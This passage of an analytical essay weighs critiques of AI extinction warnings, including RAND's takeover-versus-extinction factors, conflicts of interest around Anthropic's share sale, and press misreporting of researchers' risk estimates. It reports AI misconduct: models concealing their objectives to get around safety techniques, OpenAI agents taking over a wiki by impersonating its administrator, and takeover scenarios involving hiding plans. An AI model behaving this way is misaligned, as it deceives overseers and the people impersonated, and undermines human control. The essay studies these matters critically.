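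Security is also hard to rely on against a superintelligence that works inside the company. Companies already use AI to write much of their software, and may soon use it to run their defenses. In Christiano's scenario, the attacker is an insider that helped build those defenses. Security teams already limit what any one employee can do alone, but they have never had to do this when the insider was more capable than everyone checking its work and supplied most of the company's labor. Better security would still give people more time, which is one reason Christiano wants developers to strengthen it before they make their models smarter.

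### Could AI actually kill everyone?

Other critics doubt that AI could kill everyone soon, even if it tried. Shahin Kaveh argues that supply chains and logistics rule out extinction within the decade. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a similar case in *Noema* magazine in 2023. AI depends on people for electricity, raw materials, chips and data centers. To do without people, it would need fully automated mines, ships, power plants and chip factories, and everything that connects them. Robots are improving more slowly than software. A superintelligence would presumably understand this dependence, they argue, and try to preserve the people who kept it running.

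An AI that killed the world's power plant workers would soon lose its own electricity, which is a strong objection to extinction within a year or two of superintelligence. Whether the objection holds for a whole decade depends on how quickly machines could replace human labor. Suppose an AI economy needed a billion capable robots and started with a million. That would take about ten doublings, so a superintelligence built in 2028 would get there in 2038 if the number of robots doubled every year, or in 2033 if it doubled every six months. Factories, mines and power stations take time to build whoever designs them, though a superintelligence would be unusually good at engineering.

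Richards and colleagues also think that every step toward a fully automated economy would give people a chance to intervene. But people could use those chances only if AI had not already taken over. An AI could also depend on people without obeying them, just as kings depended on peasants for food but still ruled them.

One of their examples also suggests that extinction doesn't require hostility. They note that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian changed the atmosphere and may have helped cause a mass extinction, in which many species more intelligent than plants died out. They use the case to show that intelligence doesn't decide which species survive, but any harm the plants did was also unintended. An AI economy that changed the environment to suit its machines could likewise kill people without any intent to harm them.

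The most systematic study of the question is RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate damage to the climate. They found that this would be immensely difficult because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. But they could not rule extinction out. They identified four things an AI would need to cause it, and a takeover would not require all of them.

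| What the AI would need | For extinction | For a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| An aim of killing everyone | Yes, according to RAND, though extinction might also be a side effect | No |
| Control of important physical systems | Yes | Some, and people could operate them on its behalf |
| The ability to persuade people and hide its plans | Yes | Yes, at least until nobody could stop it |
| The ability to survive without people | Yes | No |

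The arguments about supply chains and human resilience therefore mainly concern whether everyone would die after a takeover, the last factor in the three-part calculation. Someone who finds them convincing should estimate a lower probability of extinction within ten years than Hubinger does. They affect Christiano's estimate for a takeover much less, because in his scenario the power stations keep running and their staff keep working.

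## Do the people giving the warnings gain from them?

Some people who warn about AI gain from the warnings. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that AI could threaten humanity, and a few weeks later it raised more money in its first share sale than any company before it. But many people who give similar warnings have no AI to sell, and AI companies also have strong reasons to play down the danger.

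Critics say the warnings may advertise how powerful a product is, invite regulation that keeps competitors out, or draw attention away from the harm AI already does. A fourth criticism is that the people giving the warnings may be sincere, but have come to believe something outsiders find absurd because they mostly listen to one another.

### Fear as advertising

James O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in *Noema* magazine, argues that executives who warn of catastrophe while building AI present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians. He thinks this helps them raise money. If a company is building the last invention people will ever need, investors may stop applying normal business standards to it. Paris Marx, a left-wing technology critic, has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that hypes AI products, according to Wennerberg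 (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*

Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares, gives this charge some support. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks in the 335-page filing. The founders wrote that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Ortutay considers this mix of enormous risk and potential to be, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point. The company still raised more than $81 billion on November 19, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

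But US law requires companies to tell investors about their risks, so a long list of risks may simply reflect careful lawyers. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, found that Anthropic's list ran to 69,800 words and Meta's earlier one to 15,600, but the quantum computing company Quantinuum's ran to 50,400.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. In the filing, Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. These admissions would be poor advertising to customers who want dependable software, but investors may take a warning about superintelligence as a sign of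 enormous profits. The charge that Anthropic gains from its warnings is therefore more plausible for the share sale than for its everyday business.

AI companies also didn't invent the idea that AI could be an existential threat, though they may have repeated it because it helped them. Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom described the danger long before chatbots were on sale, and O'Sullivan traces the idea back to the 1950s. He suspects that forecasts of AGI within five to twenty years have lasted because they are near enough to attract investment but too distant for anyone to be held accountable soon. That explanation doesn't fit forecasts for 2027, because the forecasters will soon have to explain themselves if they are wrong.

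### Rules that keep competitors out

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open models as competitors. Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models.

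Anyone can check those exemptions, so they are better evidence than either man's account of Anthropic's motives. They protect a start-up with a small model, which weakens the charge. But they would not protect a start-up that was about to catch up with Anthropic, the competitor Anthropic has most reason to fear, so they don't refute the charge.

Kahn compares AI companies with restaurants. Large chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than family restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. Far fewer companies can afford to train a leading AI model, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much competition would survive regulation. But Kahn is right that a rule can favor a large company and still protect the public.

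Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Such lobbying would be hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic wants rules as strict as possible, though a company could ask for regulation and then try to shape it to suit itself.

El Louadi similarly claims that dominant companies pose as the only credible guardians of safety and so gain immunity from antitrust and privacy rules. In September 2026, however, talk of safety led to an antitrust lawsuit against them.

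Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on September 18, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) summarizes their case. The plaintiffs allege that the companies reached an agreement to slow down, largely on September 12, when Amodei published his essay on pacing and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported it. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable.

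The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety.

The lawsuit doesn't prove its own claims, but it shows that calling for a slowdown can lead to legal costs. Amodei had anticipated this and asked the government to mediate the talks or at least permit them. The case also suggests how the companies could profit from a slowdown. If every leading developer spent less on new models at the same time, all would save money without losing customers to one another. An outsider can't tell from their public agreement alone whether they were motivated by fear, savings or both.

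### Do the warnings crowd out present harms?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on bias in AI, sees talk of existential risk as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, made a similar argument in November 2025, when she told an audience that three or four companies are concentrating power in plain sight while the public discusses "science-fiction scenarios", according to El Louadi. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on ordinary chatbot errors since its first safety policy.

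If the critics are right about the public, reading about extinction should make people less concerned about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They preregistered the experiments by recording their hypotheses and methods in advance.

Each participant outside the control group read five headlines with short introductions, all on one of three topics: existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table gives the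 change in ratings of *immediate* harms among people who had read about existential risks, compared with the control group.

| Experiment (2024) | Participants | AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Likelihood (1–10) | Impact (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3,000, US | +0.18 | | |
| May | 3,000, US and UK | | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June | 4,800, US | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

Only the first result, an increase, remained clearly significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The drop of 0.42, the only result that supports the critics, fell just short of significance after the correction, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The June results give a plausible range of about −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a drop of 0.42 unlikely, although participants in May rated only one randomly chosen harm and those in June rated them all. Reading about existential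 risks made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they still considered immediate harms more likely.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or job losses. They cannot show the effect of months of coverage, and they measured opinions on an online survey platform, not the priorities of legislators or donors. O'Sullivan is mostly concerned with those priorities. He complains that President Biden's executive order on AI put its strongest obligations on the largest models, and that Britain created a taskforce for extreme risks, while protections for workers under constant algorithmic surveillance remained inadequate. A government may have time for only one of these problems even if voters worry about both.

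On this point, Swoboda and colleagues cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. One state in one year is weak evidence, but it is the opposite of what the critics would predict. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but anyone can check which bills Newsom signed. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data may do little to prevent an AI takeover.

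### A small circle of believers

O'Sullivan also argues that the fear of superintelligence spread because a wealthy movement funded it, not because experts broadly agreed. He traces the fear through the rationalists, an online community around Yudkowsky that relied heavily on thought experiments, to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Donors from that movement fund AI safety research, and some of its members have taken jobs in government and at AI companies. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates risk, cites a *Washington Post* article in which critics thought the claims "sound closer to a religion than research".

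Wennerberg found the same gap at an event for Marx's new book. When he asked why activists against extinction and activists against data centers had so little to do with each other, the audience laughed. He believes AI safety researchers are sincere, but he finds their calm strange, since most people who expected a serious chance of extinction next year would be terrified. However, calm is weak evidence of insincerity, because doctors discuss fatal diseases calmly every day.

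The people giving the warnings do tend to share a social circle. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, experts were far more likely than superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meeting. If nine employees of AI companies have read the same books and talk to the same friends, one mistake in those books could mislead all nine, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than nine independent judgments.

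But some of the best-known people giving warnings came from outside this circle. Hinton and Bengio had spent decades building neural networks before they became alarmed, and Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly to speak freely. Rendall and colleagues approach the subject through the study of arms races, but they cite Bostrom repeatedly, so they are not wholly independent of the circle.

Someone with no shares in an AI company may still gain from warning about AI. A safety nonprofit needs donors who stay worried, and someone who writes a book about extinction wants people to buy it. Resigning from an AI company doesn't necessarily end a financial interest in it, because former employees may still own shares.

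### The MisAnthropic Statement

The day before Anthropic's share sale, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks counted more than 1,000 signers by November 24.

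The signers agree on little else. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Gary Marcus also signed, as did the philosopher Émile Torres, a prominent opponent of the effective altruists and rationalists. They could all sign because the text gives no probability of catastrophe. Soares can endorse it because he believes the danger is real, while someone who doesn't may object only to one company gaining so much power. The signatures are therefore evidence about Anthropic's reputation, but hardly evidence about when superintelligence will arrive or what it would do.

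Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement. The most damaging of the accompanying charges concerns Anthropic's safety policy. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. Such a promise is easy to make until a company has to keep it, and Anthropic gave it up as competition grew. Khlaaf said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used in its marketing.

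This is good evidence that there are limits to what Anthropic will give up for caution, but not that its staff doubt the danger. They may, as Coxon said, fear superintelligence but trust nobody else to build it. They could sincerely believe this, even though the reasoning is very convenient for people whose company profits from it and may be badly mistaken.

Some signers have commercial interests too. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which competes directly with Anthropic. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because of his shares has as much reason to dismiss what Wolf and Babuschkin say.

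### Reasons to play the danger down

Companies more often understate the harm their products do, and Swoboda and colleagues give tobacco and energy as examples. AI developers have similar reasons to reassure people, since fear can bring regulation, lawsuits and lost customers. The investor Gavin Baker complained in August that Amodei was turning the public against AI, which feeds opposition to data centers and makes business harder for the whole industry. Amodei answered that the public distrusts AI companies mainly for other reasons, and that the fairest criticism is that they haven't yet delivered the benefits they promised.

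Companies can also keep departing employees quiet. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a report that Anthropic put concealed non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements and dropped them only after the public criticized OpenAI for doing the same. Such clauses mean that outsiders hear fewer complaints from former employees.

A company can exaggerate a distant danger that makes its technology sound impressive and understate a nearer one that might require it to slow down. In August, Anthropic publicly understated how much AI was speeding up its research, which fits this pattern.

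### What a motive changes

*The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) proposes a camp for people who hold two compatible beliefs, that AI executives may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone.

Suppose a reader gives a danger a 20% chance of being real. An expert with nothing to gain would warn about it 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. After hearing this expert's warning, the reader should raise the estimate to

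0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%.

Now suppose the warning comes from an executive who profits from alarm and would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. The estimate should then rise only from 20% to 27%. It should stay at 20% if the executive would warn equally often in either case, and fall only if the executive were more likely to warn about an imaginary danger than a real one. Self-interest can therefore make a warning uninformative, but it rarely makes the warning a reason to feel safer. Assurances that everything is under control are likewise weaker evidence when they come from an executive who profits from calm.

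The discount applies to claims that a listener has to take on someone's word, not to arguments whose steps the listener can check. Russell's argument about the coffee-fetching robot is equally strong whether a professor or a salesman makes it, and LeCun's commercial interests don't weaken his objection to it. But outsiders can't check the speedup that Anthropic's staff reported, or the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. The company was preparing to sell shares, which matters a great deal when judging claims like these.

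## How have journalists and commentators judged the warnings?

Journalists mostly quoted Coxon and Hubinger accurately in September 2026, but several outlets ran headlines that made the danger sound nearer or more certain than either man had claimed. Few of the columnists and reviewers discussed here dismiss the danger altogether. More often they consider it real, or at least possible, but think the people warning about it explain it badly.

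### Headlines compared with the posts

Two technology sites mixed up Coxon's and Hubinger's claims, in opposite ways. In his thread, Coxon gave a deadline of the end of the decade but no probability. Hubinger replied with a probability of more than 10% for the next ten years.

HotHardware's headline, *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026), attributes Hubinger's deadline to Coxon. It also calls Coxon a safety researcher, which is Hubinger's job, although Coxon had worked on pretraining. A caption in the article accuses Anthropic of choosing to suppress what it knows about the risk, which is odd because the head of its alignment science team had just discussed the risk on X.

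The Auton AI News headline *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) attributes the other half of Hubinger's claim, the 10% figure, to Coxon and shortens its period from the next decade to 2030. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance of extinction by the end of 2030 implies a chance of about 22% over ten years, roughly double Hubinger's minimum. Chen's article begins by attributing the figure to Hubinger and giving the period as the next decade, so anyone who read past the headline could have seen that it was wrong.

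*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026), published by the San Francisco news site SFist, reports the speaker and period correctly but changes "more than 10%" to 10%. Hubinger gave only a lower limit, so his estimate could be 11% or 40%. Maxwell included his view that present risks are low, which most headlines left out. But she added that the 10% applied "without proper safeguards", a condition that does not appear in Hubinger's post, which she quotes in full. He was presumably estimating the risk given whatever safeguards companies actually use.

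Other outlets' headlines changed the warning less. The long headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* includes both men, the figure and the decade. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) leaves out the decade. Newsradio 600 KOGO, a San Diego radio station, replaced both the figure and the decade with "soon" in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026), a story tagged "ai-assisted".

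| Post or headline | Speaker | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's post | Coxon | None | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger's post | Hubinger | More than 10% | Next ten years |
| Tom's Hardware | Hubinger | More than 10% | Next ten years |
| Maxwell, SFist | Hubinger | 10% | Next ten years |
| CBS News | Hubinger | More than 10% | None |
| Newsradio 600 KOGO | Hubinger | None | "Soon" |
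| Leong, HotHardware | Coxon | None | By 2036 |
| Chen, Auton AI News | Coxon | 10% | By 2030 |

Even the accurate headlines are slightly imprecise. Read literally, a chance that AI "could" kill all humans is a chance that AI will be able to do so, but Hubinger was estimating the chance that it will happen.

### Softened claims and wrong labels

The Associated Press softened the warning in a report that MPR News ran as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In the report, Coxon warns that some AI developers believe the technology could "threaten human life" by the end of the decade. He had written that it could "kill us all". "Some" is arguably better than his own wording, since nobody knows how many developers hold this belief. But many ordinary products threaten human life, so a reader would not learn from this version that he meant extinction.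 The report does not mention Hubinger's reply.

Fortune also ran an Associated Press story, but with a headline describing Coxon as quitting in alarm at what he saw in "3 years of working at the lab". He had spent nearly all of that time at OpenAI. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, that he was at Anthropic for four months, while the dates in TechSpot put it at about two.

Axios called Coxon a whistleblower in the headline of that interview, although he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried instead that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* uses a label he would probably reject, since he also told Mills that "the word doom is kind of silly".

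Such labels affect how much weight a reader gives his testimony. Someone who trains models is well placed to judge how fast they are improving, but less well placed than a safety researcher to judge whether the company's safety methods will work. A whistleblower might have documents to support his claims. Coxon offered his judgment and what he had heard colleagues say in private. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) was unusual in pointing out that outsiders could not verify those conversations.

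Open Magazine also explained that Hubinger's figure was his own and not an official Anthropic estimate. The Straits Times did not preserve this distinction in the AI-generated summary it placed above a report from the news agency AFP. According to the summary, Anthropic "admits that it lacks a clear plan" to control superintelligent AI, but the report correctly attributes that statement to Hubinger. Human editors made mistakes too. The headline quotes Coxon as saying "playing with our lives" when he wrote "gambling", and the report dates a blog post by OpenAI's chief scientist to September 13, four days after the report was published.

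The mistakes went in both directions, but those in the headlines mostly made the danger sound closer or the claim more certain. A headline has room for a frightening outcome and a date, and qualifications are the easiest words to cut.

### Coverage in November

Christiano's estimates were harder to report because he gave two, for different periods and under different assumptions. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reported them well. The full headline adds the condition "if Labs Fail to Take Proactive Steps", and the article explains that his other estimate, 10%, covers one year and does not depend on that condition.

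Christiano's one-year and three-year figures are not directly comparable, because the three-year figure assumes that companies do nothing useful. A steady 10% a year would come to 27% over three years, so reaching 50% would require a risk of about 25% in each of the second and third years. Christiano may expect the danger to more than double after the first year, but part of the increase could come from the assumption about companies. EconoTimes was less careful, reporting the one-year risk as 10% when Christiano had described it as more like 10% than 1%.

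Writers who follow AI closely took some care with METR's findings that month. Bot Mutiny's headline described METR as "estimating" that Anthropic was improving its models "about" twice as fast. Brinsa warned readers in his title that the evidence was mostly redacted, and Newsroom America's headline limited the latest gains in time horizons to verifiable tasks. But none of these headlines gave METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, and "about twice" suggests a much narrower range.

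Large newspapers are not always careful with these forecasts. The *Guardian* and the *Independent*, for example, confused the most likely year in *AI 2027* with its authors' median forecasts.

### Taking the warnings at face value

Some commentators regard the warnings as sober. Writing for The Next Web, Stanciuc argued that the September exchange exposed "a trap" rather than hypocrisy. Everyone involved seems to believe the risk is real, but each company thinks stopping alone would give the lead to whoever worries least. Coxon left because he no longer accepted that reasoning, while Hubinger stayed and admitted the problem was unsolved.

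This is a good answer to people who ask why anyone who feared extinction would keep working at an AI company, because it shows how the employees' behavior can be consistent with their stated beliefs. But it gives no reason to think those beliefs are correct, since a group can be caught in the same trap even if it has overestimated the danger.

Some reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* focused on its claim, while others also commented on the people making it or on the writing. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* argues that when a book predicts everyone's death, the only question that matters is whether it is right. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* introduces MIRI as a loosely organized group of weird people, one of whom won't stop wearing a sparkly top hat in public. Transformer's *Book Review* says the book should be a wake-up call but is a chore to read.

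The Argument has the better principle, because neither a hat nor dull prose is evidence about superintelligence. But style does affect whether anyone acts on a warning, so reviewers had reason to mention it.

### Comparisons with religion

Other commentators treat the warnings as closer to a faith. According to Marcus, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, the *New York Times* likened the book to Scientology, while the physicist Max Tegmark called it the most important of the decade. But the newspaper also published a profile of Yudkowsky by Kevin Roose, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, judged fair and mostly accurate.

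A comparison with religion is only an insult unless the critic shows that the believers ignore evidence. Collier makes the best attempt to show this in *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review for *Asterisk* magazine. She counts herself among those who worry about superintelligence, and she considers Yudkowsky's older blog posts coherent, though she disagrees with them. She complains that his conclusion has stayed the same for nearly twenty years while the technology has changed completely.

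Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI will have alien goals because companies grow their models instead of designing them by hand. Collier notes that in 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to design AI by hand and still reached the same conclusion, arguing that an AI's values would warp as it rapidly improved itself. If both methods lead to disaster, the use of grown models can't be the main reason to expect it.

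Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that any superintelligence would be dangerous, however it was built. Collier anticipates this and asks why, then, so much of their book is about how today's models work. She also points out that these models learn from human writing, which might make their values less alien. When the models do harm, the reason is often easy to understand. For example, a chatbot that flatters people keeps them using it, which makes money.

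Collier's other main criticism is that the book barely defends the idea that AI will leap from below human ability to far above it. She found two sentences on this in the introduction. Without such a leap, developers would get more than one chance to learn how to align powerful systems. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review, saying that his argument does not depend on a leap. Collier disagrees, because the book says humanity will get only one real test.

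The events of 2026 have not resolved this dispute. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and it had months to observe this, which is not how people usually picture a sudden leap. But faster progress also shortens the time between generations of models, so even if developers have several chances to learn, they could have too little time to use them.

Collier therefore makes a strong case that the book argues badly, but a weaker one against the danger itself. Her view of *AI 2027* supports this reading. She calls the scenario relatively extreme, but notes that even its supporters expect several competing AI systems to become more capable and power-seeking over years, which would give people chances to catch them.

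### A real danger, badly described

Marcus summed up his verdict on the book as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." Several commentators take this position, though they disagree about what the warnings get wrong.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal site Lawfare, Kraus (2025) objects mainly to Yudkowsky's certainty. Yudkowsky had told Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Kraus replies that nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in taking over, or how the world will change before anyone builds one. He thinks this uncertainty also counts against skeptics who claim to have won the argument, since even a small chance of extinction may be too high.

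The third question is the most original part of Kraus's review. In the book's story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis as soon as it finishes training, yet its developer does no real safety testing. Companies adopt it without asking questions, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus found it implausible that nobody would have become more careful by the time AI was that capable. He expected job losses, scams and other visible trouble to alarm people first.

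A year later, AI systems had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and much of what Kraus predicted had happened. The two leading companies had shown far more caution than Sable's developer. OpenAI had paused training twice and shelved a model that did poorly in alignment tests, and outside evaluators were working inside both companies.

But people did not always learn of the trouble promptly. In the Techdirt column *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on tasks. They created an account that looked like the administrator's by replacing one Latin letter in the name with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public. So Kraus was right that warning signs would appear, but this one could not alarm the public until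 it was disclosed.

Moody objects to the word "rogue" as an unhelpful comparison with human behavior that attracts clicks and hides more important issues. The criticism is useful because "rogue" suggests rebellion, and an agent that looks for a place to exchange notes may just be trying to finish its assignment. The wiki episode is still disturbing when described more neutrally, because the agents impersonated a real person and nobody knows why they did it that way. Moody's own headline also reports that researchers are increasingly concerned and want AI development to slow down.

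The security experts whom Hall interviewed for *Scientific American* saw the same incidents as a reason for tighter oversight, not panic. More than 100 organizations, including Anthropic and two of those experts' companies, had signed an open letter released by OpenAI calling for joint work on cyberdefense. Security teams can start this work without settling any argument about superintelligence. But the article could leave readers thinking that Coxon and his critics disagreed only about how to interpret a few break-ins.

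### What studies of the press have found

Individual headlines cannot show whether the press as a whole exaggerates. A few researchers have examined larger samples of coverage and mostly find less hype than its critics might expect.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analyzed coverage of AI in three leading US daily newspapers. The tone was mostly cautious, and articles dealt more with everyday uses and current effects than with speculative futures. Coverage was more positive when only an AI tool's developers or vendors discussed it. If tone depends partly on whom reporters quote, the alarming coverage of September 2026 is less surprising, because the developers' own employees were alarmed that month.

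Existential risk also seems to be a minor theme worldwide. Researchers who sorted news from 27 countries about the harms of AI into six categories found that existential risks ranked fifth, ahead of only environmental risks. Risks to society came first, followed by legal and rights-related risks. In a comparison of six countries, left-leaning and right-leaning US outlets prioritized different risks and reported them in politicized language.

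A study described in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* focused more on how newspapers tell the story. It found that all three newspapers in its sample commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. The study calls this "mediated technological drama" and argues that journalists become actors in the stories they report. This fits the other findings, since a newspaper can write about extinction rarely but dramatically.

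In a master's thesis on UK news, Horvathova examined how portrayals of AI as an existential risk overlap with science fiction. She concluded that the media help construct myths about technology. She closely read selected articles, a method that can show how such language works but not how common it is.

These studies predate Coxon's resignation, and they cover news articles, while his warning spread mainly through posts on X. Counting topics also can't show whether the press gives existential risk too much or too little space, because that depends on whether Hubinger is right about the danger. Nor does measuring tone show whether an article is accurate, since even a calm report can attribute a quote to the wrong person.

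Research on readers can also get a misleading headline. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured which risks participants thought likely and important, but the University of Zurich announced them under the title *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025), which sounds like a finding about which risks are worse.

### Too casual or too careful

Accurate reporting would not solve every problem, because the people giving the warnings often don't sound as if they expect a catastrophe. Wennerberg thinks Hubinger announced possible extinction "as if it were a fun little factoid", in the tone someone might use to mention that many colleagues play the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. Tom's Hardware also treated the warning lightly, joking under its accurate headline that the chance of extinction was slightly lower than that of the New York Jets, a football team, reaching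 the playoffs.

Wennerberg finds the opposite fault in a long post by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, complaining that its dry qualifications bury the threat. Responding to the AI Futures Project's November forecast, Shlegeris wrote that there was perhaps a 20% chance that within a year AI misalignment would stop readers from living normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of related damage such as a major war. Joe Bernstein, a *New York Times* reporter, questioned how anyone could believe an apocalypse was near and respond with a long, carefully worded post.

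The qualifications matter, however. Shlegeris was describing a wide range of disasters over one year, and Hubinger a single outcome over ten. Wennerberg treats the two statements as similar, then writes that he would be out of his mind if he believed in a 10% to 50% chance of human extinction *next year*, which neither man had claimed. Spread evenly over the decade, Hubinger's minimum is about 1% a year. That is still appalling, but it is easier to see how someone could believe it and still go to work.

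Wennerberg also suspects that some people enjoy imagining the end of the world. In the AI Futures Project's preferred plan, development slows down until researchers can align superintelligence, and in 2040 people drink champagne at an "End Of The World Party" while they wait to see what it does. The plan where nobody builds superintelligence gets only a few short paragraphs. He contrasts the forecasters with the conservative writer Gregory Conti, who simply wants to shut AI down. His observation about the prose is fair, but it is weak evidence of what the forecasters want. They consider a permanent halt unrealistic, and they have less to explain about a world where ordinary life continues.

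Blunt language is one solution to the tone problem. When Alexander was choosing which AI safety groups to fund, he asked MIRI what it offered that better-connected organizations did not, and it answered "moral clarity". In his review for Astral Codex Ten, he adds that most people in the field are uncertain and confused. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is clear and includes the condition that headlines tend to drop, but it leaves no room for the doubts Kraus raised.

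A warning can be short without being flippant or falsely certain. Hubinger's view fits in one sentence: he thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill everyone by September 2036, and he is worried about future superintelligence, not present models. That sentence has no exclamation mark and would be harder for a headline writer to misstate, though it would probably have attracted fewer than 40 million views.

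### Questions to ask of a report

A reader can catch most of these errors by asking who made the claim, what event they meant, what period it covers, what conditions it depends on, and what evidence supports it. These questions also help with headlines that contain no obvious mistake, such as an earlier EconoTimes headline that gave Alex Turner's estimate of AI's "10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity" as one in three.

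The figure comes from one researcher, who had already left Google DeepMind, so it is not a company's position. It is for the death of humanity, so it can't be compared directly with Christiano's estimates, which are for a takeover. Hubinger's estimate is a better comparison because it is for the same event over the same length of time. The figure doesn't conflict with Hubinger's, since "more than 10%" has no upper limit.

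The headline states no condition, so a reader would have to check whether Turner assumed companies would continue at their present pace, as the AI Futures Project does, or allowed for the chance that they slow down.

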